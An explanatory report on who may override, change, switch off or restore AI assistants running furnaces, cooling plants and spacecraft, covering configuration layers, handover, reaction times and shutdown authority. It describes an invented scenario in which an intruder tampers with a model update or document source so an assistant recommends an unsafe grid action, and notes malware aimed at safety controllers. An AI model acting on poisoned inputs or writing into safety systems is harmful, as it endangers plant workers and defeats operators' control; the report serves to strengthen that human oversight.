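# Who May Override, Change, Switch Off or Restore an AI Assistant in Industrial and Space Operations

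## What can be changed in an AI assistant, and who is in a position to change it

In industrial and space operations, an AI assistant advises the people running equipment or acts on that equipment within limits they have set. It may suggest settings for a chemical plant, help engineers schedule repairs on a power grid, or plan the next drive of a rover on another planet. Someone must have the authority to overrule the assistant, change how it behaves, switch it off and restore an earlier version. Plants and space agencies worked out such rules for older automation. But the parts of an AI assistant may be in different places and belong to different companies, and some of them can change without anyone at the plant doing anything.

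Suppose a refinery uses an assistant to recommend settings for a furnace that heats crude oil. One evening it recommends a higher temperature than the night-shift operator would choose. She distrusts the recommendation, and she knows the vendor updated the assistant that morning. She can probably leave the furnace as it is. But may she lower the highest temperature the assistant can recommend? May she switch it off for the rest of the shift, or does the shift supervisor decide that? Can anyone on site restore the previous version, or does only the vendor have it? And if she follows the recommendation and the furnace tubes overheat, who is responsible?

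### Where the assistant runs

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers as a stack of levels, known as the Purdue Model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses these levels to describe where AI fits in a plant. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or move physical equipment. Level 0 consists of field devices such as sensors and valve actuators. Level 1 holds the local controllers, each regulating one part of the process, and some newer ones run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads. At level 2, operators watch and steer a unit through screens and supervisory software, and AI looks for early signs of equipment trouble. Level 3 covers the whole site, including its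 production records, and AI models there forecast maintenance and give operators recommendations. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network, where CISA expects to find most large language models, possibly working on data exported from the plant.

The refinery assistant fits best at level 3, since it reads plant data and gives advice. If the refinery let it change the furnace setting itself, it would also be working at levels 2 and 1. CISA urges caution at those levels because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments.

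The level also determines who has access. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the plant without giving an outside AI system a standing connection back in. The vendor can then change the model as often as it likes without directly affecting the furnace, because a person has to relay the model's advice to the plant.

In space operations, who can access an assistant depends on whether it runs on the ground or on board the spacecraft. Mission staff can access a ground assistant much as a refinery's staff can access a server. The crew, if there is one, can access an assistant on board, as can anyone authorized to send it commands by radio while the link is open.

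### The six layers of a configuration

A vendor's update to an AI assistant could change several different things. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists what an AI deployment depends on, including model weights, the documents it retrieves, the software that connects its components, cloud providers and update channels. For deciding who may do what, it is more useful to sort by what determines the assistant's behaviour. This is its configuration, which has six layers: the model version, the instructions, the tools and permissions, the operating limits, the stored memory, and whether the system is on.

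The model version is the trained network, a large file of numbers that turns readings and questions into advice. If it sits in the vendor's cloud, the vendor can replace it overnight, and the refinery may learn of the change from a notice or from unusual advice. If it sits on a plant server, somebody on site has to install the new file or leave a connection open for it, so the refinery can refuse the update. CISA advises plants to ask vendors where they host their models and whether the product can run on site without a constant link to the vendor. Hosting and connection largely determine who controls updates, but running the model on site does not let the refinery alter the network itself unless it built the model or can retrain it.

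Instructions are text that the model receives before any question, such as directions to favour fuel savings or flag doubtful sensor readings. Developers call the main block of this text the system prompt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its business customers usually address a model through it. The text is often stored in the vendor's software, where the vendor can edit it in a minute and the furnace operator may never see it.

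Tools and permissions determine which data the assistant can read and which systems it can write to. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that permission should only ever shrink as it passes from one party to the next. If C₁ is the set of things the first party in the chain may do, C₂ the set for the second, and so on, then the last agent's effective authority is

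A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

with any expired permissions struck out. Say the refinery lets the vendor's product read temperatures and write furnace settings, and the product passes on to the assistant only the right to read. The assistant then cannot write, and neither can any helper program it calls. Tallam reports that the rule held on every trial of a prototype, though the prototype covers only the core of the policy software and has not yet faced a benchmark with live agents. For the refinery, the useful fact is that permissions exist at both ends. The vendor's software fixes what the assistant can ask for, and the plant's control system fixes what the plant will accept, so the plant's own control engineers can withdraw write access without asking the vendor.

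OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the US workplace-safety rule for plants that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow. Employers must also write procedures that cover the consequences of leaving the operating limits and the steps for getting back. An assistant's own limits should lie within the safe ones. Where they are set matters, because the model may misapply an instruction to stay below a certain temperature, whereas the same limit in a level 1 controller holds whatever the model outputs. Only people with engineering access to the control system can change the controller's limit. The safety instrumented system is outside the configuration altogether and uses separate sensors, logic and valves to bring the process to a safe state when it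 crosses a limit.

Stored memory covers what the assistant keeps from earlier shifts and the documents it looks up before answering. Thapa and colleagues describe an imagined grid assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor advisories and internal procedures. Many people edit files like these. A technician who corrects a manual changes the assistant's behaviour, probably without knowing it, and the model's version number stays the same. People investigating a bad recommendation will probably check this layer last.

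More parties can control whether the system is on than can control any other layer, though this layer looks the simplest. The vendor can withdraw the service, and so can the company whose model the vendor uses in its product. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to comply when a request to pause or stop genuinely comes from Anthropic. The refinery's network staff can cut the connection. The operator may have a stop button on her screen if someone asked for one when the refinery bought the product.

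All six layers also exist on a spacecraft, but the radio link makes some much easier to change than others. A new limit is a few numbers, and a new instruction is a few lines of text. A new model is a large file that may take a long time to send, and it must fit the computer already on board. Mission control may therefore have a clear right to replace the model but be unable to do so for weeks, during which it can change only the layers around the model, such as limits and instructions.

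### Four control rights

A control right is a recognised power over a deployed system. Overriding the assistant means setting aside its output or taking over its task while it stays installed. The night operator overrides it when she leaves the furnace setting unchanged, but it may recommend the hotter setting again ten minutes later. If it were running the furnace instead of advising on it, she would have to take over the process by hand, which is much harder. Modifying the assistant means changing any layer of its configuration. Disabling it means stopping it, or one of its functions, from acting at all. Its work then passes to fallback control, which is either conventional automation or a person at the controls. Restoring means returning the system to an earlier configuration, or returning the plant to the control method it used before the assistant was installed.

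The right to restore an assistant is of little use unless an earlier version has been kept. CISA recommends that plants maintain a "known good state", which for an assistant means a recorded configuration that people have tested and accepted. The agencies also want failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual control. If the vendor's cloud keeps only the current model, a refinery can fall back on manual control but cannot restore the previous version of the assistant.

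Software designers classify interventions differently. Tallam lists six ways to intervene in an agent's work: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback. Some fit within the four rights. A pause is a short disablement, and narrowing an agent's permissions is a modification of the tools layer. But "modify" in this list means changing the details of one proposed action, which in a plant is closer to an override, and "rollback" means undoing an effect the agent has already had. A company can often reverse a wrong database entry, but it cannot undo the overheating of a furnace tube, and restoring last week's model does not cool the tube.

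### Who "the operator" is

Rules and contracts assign these rights to roles, and the most common role, "operator", has three meanings. In plant rules, an operator is a person at the controls. OSHA requires the employer's emergency procedures to assign responsibility for shutdown to "qualified operators". eCFR's *Operating procedures*, the parallel rule in the online text of US federal regulations, also uses the word for a company in the same section: "the owner or operator" must write the procedures that assign shutdown to "qualified operators".

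In infrastructure guidance, "operator" mostly means the company. CISA addresses "critical infrastructure owners and operators" throughout, but it also describes alarm errors that distract operators, who can only be people. The ambiguity matters in at least one place, where the agencies advise buyers to specify the conditions under which AI features can be disabled, "with control given to the operator". The same list says operators may not want vendors to train AI on their data, and those operators are clearly companies. The advice therefore probably means that the refinery, for example, should control the switch rather than the vendor, though someone working in the control room could reasonably read it as giving control to them.

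AI developers use the word "operator" for a customer. Anthropic defines operators as companies and individuals that access Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products and services, and users as the people who then converse with the model. It generally gives the most trust to itself, then to operators, then to users, though it says that the order is not strict and that operators cannot override some user entitlements. If the vendor had built the furnace assistant on Claude, the vendor would be the operator, and the woman responsible for the furnace would be a user, who would generally be given less trust than the vendor.

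"The operator may disable the assistant" could mean that the night shift, the refinery or the vendor has that right, so this report uses a separate term for each role. The developer is the company that builds the model or the product containing it, including the vendor that maintains it; a single assistant can have two developers. The operating organisation is the company or agency that runs the plant or mission and uses the assistant. The operator is always a person at the controls, on the ground or on board. The supervisor is the person with authority over operators, such as a shift supervisor or a flight director.

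### Authority, ability and responsibility

Naming the role still leaves open what the role has. Authority is permission to act, ability is being technically able to act, and responsibility is having to answer for the result. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, argue that the responsibility a person bears should be commensurate with that person's ability and authority to control the system. Work on highly automated cars has produced a stricter version, which ranks the three:

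responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to decide, and they should have authority only over what they are able to carry out. Ability includes time, tools and staff as well as skill, so an operator who has a working off switch but only four seconds to use it may not have the ability to do so. Authority to control the process is also different from authority to change who or what controls it. The night operator surely has authority to control her furnace, but before she disables the assistant she needs to know whether she also has authority to change who or what controls the furnace.

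Designers sometimes break the ranking on purpose. HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars, let the car take over in an emergency when the driver was too slow to react. The driver could still take control back, because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the car. Plants and missions may have similar reasons for giving a person the final right to override, but she may be unable to use that right, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible as if she could.

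A company may be unable to make the exact change it is ordered to make. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including customers the order did not cover.

Thapa and colleagues construct a grid scenario in which an intruder is able to modify an assistant but has no authority to do so. The intruder tampers with a model update or a document source, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action to an operator who is tired and short of time. The scenario is invented, but a vendor that pushes an update without the refinery's consent uses the same update channel, and the vendor's update and the intruder's may look alike from the control room.

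People can have the means and the permission to stop a machine without any of them being responsible for doing so. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders pass him for more than twenty minutes. A marked stop button was beside them and any of them was free to press it, but stopping the escalator was no particular rider's job. A transit employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later. CISA holds that "humans are responsible for functional safety", which rules out the assistant but leaves open which human is responsible.

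One study offers some evidence on which gap is more common. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them. In the cases where someone could have stopped the system, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents. The 80 percent is probably too high as a general rate, since a fault that somebody stops early is less likely to become a recorded incident. The split between kinds of harm is more useful here, because furnaces and rovers fall on the physical side, where permission to stop the machine may do little until an engineer also provides the means.

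Setting the six layers against the four rights produces twenty-four questions, each of which needs a named role as its answer.

| Layer | Override | Modify | Disable | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Who may set aside what a new version recommends? | Who may install an update, or refuse it? | Who may take the model out of service? | Who may put the previous version back? |
| Instructions | Who may depart from them for one task? | Who may rewrite them? | Who may suspend one of them? | Who may bring back the last accepted text? |
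| Tools and permissions | Who may take over a task the assistant does with a tool? | Who may grant or narrow access? | Who may cut off a tool altogether? | Who may give access back? |
| Operating limits | Who may run the equipment by hand outside the assistant's limits? | Who may widen or tighten them? | Who may put a limit out of action, and for how long? | Who may return to the reviewed values? |
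| Stored memory | Who may disregard what the assistant recalls? | Who may edit or delete entries? | Who may stop the assistant using its memory? | Who may reload an earlier copy? |
| On/off state | Who may do the work by hand while the assistant is on? | Who may change the conditions under which it starts and stops? | Who may switch it off? | Who may return it to service? |

Most rows will involve more than one role. In the top row, the night operator can reject the new version's advice on her own judgment, but the vendor decides on updates and may hold the only copy of the old version. If she wants the old version restored before her shift ends, she depends on someone at the vendor answering the phone and on what the contract requires that person to do.

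## Taking control back from an AI system in an industrial plant

The night operator at the refinery cannot restore last week's model on her own, but she may not need to. If the assistant is running the furnace and she distrusts it, she can take back control of the furnace and leave the decision about which model version to run until morning. Whether this works depends on how engineers connected the assistant to the plant and how much time she has.

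### From the setpoint to the valve

A plant controls a furnace through setpoints, which are target values such as an outlet temperature of 360 °C. A local controller reads the thermometer and moves the fuel valve to close the gap between target and reading. The most common type is the PID controller, whose three terms respond to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes PID controllers as the base of plant automation and covers many AI methods that augment rather than replace them. An AI system that controls a plant often chooses the setpoint while a PID controller moves the valve. Other AI systems set the valve position directly, so no conventional controller is already running the valve when somebody wants to take over.

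An advisory assistant shows a setpoint on a screen for the operator to enter or ignore, while an assistant with write access sends it straight to the controller. Both need current readings. If a thermometer sticks or the link to the vendor's cloud lags, either assistant may choose a setpoint that suited the furnace ten minutes ago. The operator can notice this before she enters the number, but when the assistant has write access, the next check is automated.

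The local controller should make that check by comparing the setpoint with limits that the plant's own engineers entered. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how much work such limits can take. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane let an AI system control the cooling plants at two sites, a university campus and a mixed commercial building. The system used reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to improve a score. It had to respect 59 limits on its own actions and 24 on the readings that would result. The building's management system then checked each action again and could alter it before passing it to the equipment.

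The facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to express all their limits mathematically. Some combinations of these limits turned out to permit no action. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the AI system handed control back to the building's ordinary rules when it had no safe action left.

Limits can be too loose as well. If the furnace controller accepts anything between 340 and 380 °C, it will reject 450 °C but accept 375 °C, which may be wrong for the crude oil being processed. Someone has to notice the unsuitable setting and switch the controller out of AI mode.

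The mode switch has to work at the controller, which should ignore anything the assistant sends once the operator has pressed the switch. A button that only sends the assistant a request to stop relies on the system the operator is trying to remove. The screen also has to show the mode of every controller the assistant uses, because the operator might take back the fuel valve while the assistant still controls the air supply. The assistant would then treat her changes as disturbances and counteract them.

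### Handing over without a jump

Pressing the switch can itself upset the process. Suppose the assistant has been setting the fuel valve directly and is holding it 62 percent open. The conventional controller has been idle, and its calculation now gives 48 percent. If the controller takes over at that setting, the valve immediately closes by 14 percentage points and the flame drops.

Control engineers avoid this with what they call bumpless transfer. Leaving out the term for the rate of change, the controller's output is

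u = K·e + I

where e is the setpoint minus the measured temperature, K is a fixed gain, and I is a running total that the controller builds up from past gaps. While the assistant has the valve, the idle controller keeps resetting its running total to

I = u_AI − K·e

where u_AI is the valve position the assistant has chosen. Say the furnace is 4 degrees too hot and K is 0.5 percent per degree. Then K·e is −2, the controller sets I to 64, and its output at the moment of transfer is 62 percent, exactly where the valve already stands. From there it closes the valve gradually, because the furnace is too hot. The method fails if the idle controller loses sight of the true valve position, for instance because the assistant writes to the valve by a route that the controller does not monitor.

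An assistant that writes setpoints causes a different jump. If it has raised the target to 372 °C and the plant's ordinary target is 360 °C, the controller can switch to 360 °C at once or lower the target by one degree a minute. The gradual change is easier on the furnace but takes twelve minutes, during which the furnace is still partly following the assistant. The designers therefore have to decide beforehand when a sudden change would do less harm than a slow handover.

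The process also retains the effects of earlier decisions. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI system and the ordinary rules, and discarded the first two hours of data after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. For example, the water in the pipes could still be at a temperature the previous controller had chosen.

Finally, fallback control has to run the process once the operator has taken over from the assistant. If the plant added the assistant to working automation, the operator can return to that automation and monitor it. If the assistant replaced manual work, she has to do that work by hand again, perhaps at a critical moment and perhaps years after she last did it.

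### Whether there is enough time

An override protects the plant only if the operator can complete it before the harm occurs:

detection time + decision time + action time < time from the fault to the hazard

Engineers call the right-hand side the process safety time. It depends on the equipment, and training does not lengthen it. Action time should include the time until the process responds, since a furnace takes time to cool after somebody presses a button. Thapa and colleagues include a similar quantity, "detection-to-containment latency", among five criteria for judging whether an AI system is fit for critical infrastructure.

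To apply the test with invented numbers, suppose a setpoint is too high and the furnace tubes reach a damaging temperature 30 minutes after it takes effect. With an advisory assistant, the operator can prevent the fault by refusing the recommendation. If she accepts it, she knows she has just changed the furnace and keeps an eye on it. An assistant with write access could make the same change while she is busy with another unit.

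| | Advisory assistant | Assistant that writes setpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 min | 20 min |
| Decision | 5 min | 6 min |
| Action | 3 min | 6 min |
| Total | 20 min | 32 min |
| Time to hazard | 30 min | 30 min |
| Result | 10 min to spare | 2 min too late |

The furnace and the mistake are the same in both columns, and most of the difference comes from detection. When the assistant has write access, the operator also has to work out whether the assistant or a sensor is at fault, switch modes, and check the valve positions before she can correct anything. The real margin could be even smaller, because an assistant that writes every five minutes may raise the setpoint again while she is thinking.

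Better warnings help most with detection. Honeywell and TotalEnergies are testing an advisory system at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a unit that turns heavy residue into coke and lighter products. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the system forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms. A warning 12 minutes earlier would cut detection in the right-hand column from 20 minutes to 8 and the total to 20, which passes. But five events are very few, and one of the warnings may have come only two minutes before the alarm. A plant also should not count on a warning from the same AI system that caused the fault, since the bad reading that led to the wrong setpoint may also keep the system from detecting the danger.

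Alarms help less when there are too many. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* reports that the Romanian refinery's control system used to produce more than two million alarms a month in normal operation. That is about 46 a minute across the site, while an industry guideline recommends that an operator receive no more than one every ten minutes. The supplier, Emerson, says its software cut the total to below 50,000 a month. Before that reduction, an alarm about the assistant could easily have gone unread for longer than the 20 minutes in the table.

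Some industrial processes happen too fast for a person to take control back from an AI system. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes an AI controller for a fusion experiment that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. In seven runs, a PID controller held the plasma from 450 to 550 milliseconds and the AI system held it from 550 to 650. A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to a signal, which is twice as long as the AI system was in control. At this speed, people can exercise control only before the run, as the researchers did by fixing the takeover window in advance, and any rescue during the run has to be automatic.

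### Who could take over in practice

In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported energy savings in cooling of around 40 percent. Staff found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the companies let the system control the equipment directly.

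*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded those in which it had low confidence and chose the best of the rest within safety limits that the data centre's operators had defined. The local control system then checked the choice against its own limits. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and conventional on-site rules would take over. If the AI system broke a safety limit, control passed automatically to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes.

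The improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. This may not be comparable with the earlier 40 percent, but Gamble and Gao say they gave up some savings by keeping the system within a narrower operating range for safety. All of these figures come from the companies that built the system. The design still suits the night operator's purposes because a named group of people could take over without anyone's permission, and working automation was ready to replace the AI system.

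The chemical company ENEOS Materials had no such automation to return to. At its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional control had never managed two of the column's valves well, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, trained an AI system on a simulator of the column. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports that operators then spent six months reviewing the system's valve settings and typing in the ones they accepted. Only after that did the AI system move the valves itself, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active. (An interlock is an automatic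 block on an unsafe action or condition.)

The first run lasted 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. Nobody took over manually, so the run did not test how well a takeover would go. ENEOS formally adopted the system the next year, and Yokogawa (2023) reported that the column used 40 percent less steam than under manual control. Both companies have an interest in a good result, but ENEOS has kept the system running for more than four years, so it probably finds it useful.

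Control Global reports that operators could stop the AI system. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant staff says operators called him several times on his cell phone during the 35 days to ask whether it was OK to stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were evidently unsure that they had the authority to stop it. Each call delayed the decision, and if nobody had picked up, the operator would have had to choose between waiting and acting without an answer. A written rule that the person at the controls may stop the AI system without asking would have removed that delay.

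The same staff said that if things went wrong they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". The DCS, or distributed control system, is the network of controllers and screens operators use to run a plant. In normal operation, operators had adjusted these two valves by hand, and the staff said that a person cannot operate both at once. They can still return to manual control, but this requires someone who is free every quarter of an hour and still remembers how to do the job.

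Yokogawa (2025) has since announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where a solvent called amine strips unwanted gases from natural gas. The company trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system. Early results showed 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use, about 5 percent less electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions by operators. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact. Operators can evidently still intervene, since Yokogawa reports fewer interventions rather than none. But neither account identifies who may remove the agents from control or describes what would replace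 them. With several agents, it is also unclear whether an operator can take back one part of the unit while the other agents keep running.

Some companies let an AI system recommend changes to the plant but leave people to make them. Evonik, a German chemical company, uses AI models at sites in Marl and Antwerp to recommend operating conditions. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything, and that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6 percent after an operator dashboard came into use in late 2024. These operators do not need to take back control because they never gave it up. But Evonik is also developing a way to send the results to its control systems automatically. If it goes ahead, its operators will need a mode switch and a fallback.

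### What the joint guidance asks for

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and other partners suggest passing an advisory AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They tell plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI systems may respond too slowly. Where AI updates the control logic itself, the agencies want points at which a person has to step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state.

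The agencies do not say how much active control is too much. NSA (2025), announcing the same guidance, calls for a human in the loop for "critical decisions", which is easier to follow. A system like Google's acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and an operator who had to approve each action would soon approve them without reading them. It makes more sense to involve the operator when the system is about to leave its usual range or when two sensors disagree. At Yokkaichi, operators approved every valve setting for six months and then stopped, so their approval served as a test of the system before it became autonomous.

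CISA also recommends setting thresholds for switching to non-AI systems when the AI system's output falls below safety or performance requirements. An experiment in Germany illustrates why a plant needs both kinds of threshold. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. It decided every three minutes when to run two gas-fired generators and a boiler, and when to charge or discharge a heat store. Its commands overwrote the ordinary rules in the local controller, which still handled the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank left the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, the controller restored the ordinary rules. The AI system resumed automatically once the temperature was back in range.

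In a 90-day simulation, the AI system kept the supply temperature slightly closer to its target than the rules did, with a deviation of 0.9 degrees against 1.1. In three days on the real equipment, the deviation was 3.5 degrees under the AI system and 1.1 under the rules, and the AI system's operating costs were slightly higher. The runs were short and began from different starting conditions, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a shortfall of a few degrees from a 70 °C target would not by itself trigger a fallback set at 45 °C, so the safety threshold could work as intended while the AI system went on running the factory worse than the rules it had replaced. A performance threshold, such as two degrees below target for six hours, would have returned control to the rules. The automatic resumption is also questionable, because an AI system that causes the same excursion every night could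 fall back and resume every night without anyone deciding that it should.

The agencies want plants to add the new ways an AI system can fail, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety and incident procedures. For the refinery, this would mean a page in the night shift's manual stating who presses the switch, what then controls the furnace and whom to tell afterwards. The guidance is voluntary, so CISA cannot make the refinery write that page, although other rules may cover the same equipment.

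### When the plant may refuse a human command

The controller that rejects a bad setpoint from the assistant can also reject one from the operator. Suppose she switches to manual and requests 395 °C, but the controller stops at 380 °C. Should it allow 395 °C?

There is a good case for letting the controller refuse an operator's command. Someone who has just taken over is often hurried and still working out what has happened, and may type 395 instead of 359. The controller cannot distinguish a number entered by the operator from one sent by the assistant or by an intruder with her password, but a fixed limit blocks all three. If a hazard develops in seconds, the time test rules out waiting for human judgement, and a protection that any command could override would be of little use in the seconds when the plant needs it.

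One reason to let the operator override a limit is that the limit can be wrong. Luo and colleagues found that some of their limits were so tight that both the AI system and the building's ordinary rules broke them, and they had to revise those limits with Trane. A limit also relies on a sensor. If a thermometer reads 30 degrees too high, the controller may withhold fuel that the furnace needs, even though the operator can see from three other instruments that the reading is false. Blocking her command can also be dangerous, since some processes become less safe when they are held back or stopped. And if responsibility should not exceed authority, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue, it is hard to blame her for what the furnace does when she cannot control it.

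When a machine overrules an operator, the disagreement is between the operator and the engineer who set the machine's limits. Suppose an engineer set a limit of 380 °C months ago, with time to calculate and colleagues to check the work, and the operator wants 395 °C tonight because of something she can see and the engineer could not. The engineer's judgement should usually win where the danger is well understood and develops quickly, and the equipment can respond safely on its own. The operator's should count for more where the situation is new, sensor readings conflict or stopping carries its own risk.

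A plant can have both operator override and protective limits if it ranks the powers clearly. The operator should always be able to overrule the AI system immediately, without giving a reason. A protective limit should bind both the operator and the AI system until a named person lifts it through a formal procedure, as plants already do when they bypass conventional protections. Google's arrangement was close to this. A human override took precedence over any action by the AI system, and the operators kept control of the operating limits.

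The AI system itself should not be able to refuse the operator's command. She can read a limit of 380 °C, question it and ask someone to change it. But if the assistant rejected her command because of its own prediction, she would have to work out during an emergency whether the prediction was any good, when that prediction might be the reason she was taking back control.

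## Who may order a shutdown or bypass a protection

After taking the furnace back from the assistant, the operator may still have to shut it down if she thinks the tubes are in danger, and different rules decide who may do that. Switching off the assistant leaves the burners lit, and the assistant may keep sending setpoints to the cooling furnace after the burners are out. Perez points out that a halted AI agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, so someone has to cancel those as well.

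### Why a plant has to stop in sequence

The furnace heats oil that flows through tubes. In an orderly stop, the operator shuts off the fuel first and keeps the oil moving to carry away the heat left in the furnace walls. If she stopped the oil first, the oil standing in the tubes would keep heating, turn partly to solid coke and perhaps cause a tube to burst. The operators of other equipment that depends on the furnace also need to know that colder oil is coming.

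Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. A running process controls heat, pressure and reacting chemicals, and halting it abruptly can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the stop was supposed to prevent. Under US workplace-safety law, even when a court orders a dangerous operation to cease, the employer must be able to stop it "in a safe and orderly manner".

Perez recounts a railway disaster that involved a similar mistake. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where hand brakes and air brakes together held it in place. That night the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters cut its fuel supply and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and their pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town, and 47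 people died. An AI system that makes small corrections all night may be holding a process steady, as the engine was helping to hold the train, so a shutdown procedure should state what the system is doing at each step and what will do it instead.

### A stop that needs nobody's permission

The safety instrumented system can stop the furnace without waiting for the operator or the assistant. If its own thermometers show that the tubes are above a set temperature, it cuts the power that holds its fuel valve open, and a spring closes the valve. A power failure also closes the valve in this common design. Perez describes the system as one of several protective layers, along with the operator's response to alarms, relief valves and physical containment. Each layer is meant to catch failures that another misses.

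This protects the furnace from a bad recommendation only if the two systems are separate. Suppose the assistant and the safety system read the same thermometer, and it sticks at 350 °C. The assistant recommends more fuel because the reading is too low, and the safety system detects nothing wrong. With separate thermometers, the same fault would affect the assistant's recommendation but not the safety system.

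Software can also break down the separation. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. According to Perez, its makers built it to reprogram the safety controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI assistant with permission to write to those controllers would give an intruder another route to them. It may be useful for an assistant to read the safety system's data, but it is hard to think of a routine task that requires it to write there.

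The safety system also responds only to conditions its designers built it to detect. One night in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. The staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the vent pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. When no automatic threshold covers a danger, someone still has to interpret it and have the authority to act on it.

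### Who may order a plant to stop

OSHA's process-safety rule makes qualified operators responsible for emergency shutdown and requires the employer's written procedures to state when one is necessary. The employer must train everyone who operates the process, including in emergency shutdown, and repeat the training at least every three years. That interval is long for a plant whose vendor updates an AI system every few weeks. The rule also requires employers to keep procedures current when the technology changes, so the refinery should revise the shutdown page when it installs the assistant rather than wait for the next training cycle.

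The person who first notices a danger may not be in charge of the unit. California addressed this in a refinery rule adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, employers must have stop-work procedures that give every employee, including contractors' employees, authority to refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any of them may also recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the qualified operator in charge of the unit. That operator may order a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. Employers must document both the recommendations and the shutdowns.

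At a California refinery, the night operator could stop the furnace without calling a manager if she is the qualified operator in charge. If a contractor's technician urged her to stop and she decided to keep the furnace running, the recommendation would still go on record. A California Legislature analysis of SB 966 describes a requirement for employers to adopt the same three powers by April 2027.

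The rule also allows her to shut down part of an operation, which arguably includes an AI assistant that is running the furnace. Even if it doesn't, it would be odd to trust her to stop the whole unit but make her ask permission to stop the software. The operators at Yokkaichi phoned a colleague before stopping the AI. A sentence in the plant's procedures authorizing them to stop it would have made the call unnecessary.

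Federal law gives other US workers a narrower protection. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects employees who refuse work they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen above a factory floor that a colleague had recently fallen through to his death. Refusing keeps the worker out of danger but does not stop the machine, so a technician could refuse to stand next to an overheating furnace and still have no right to shut it down.

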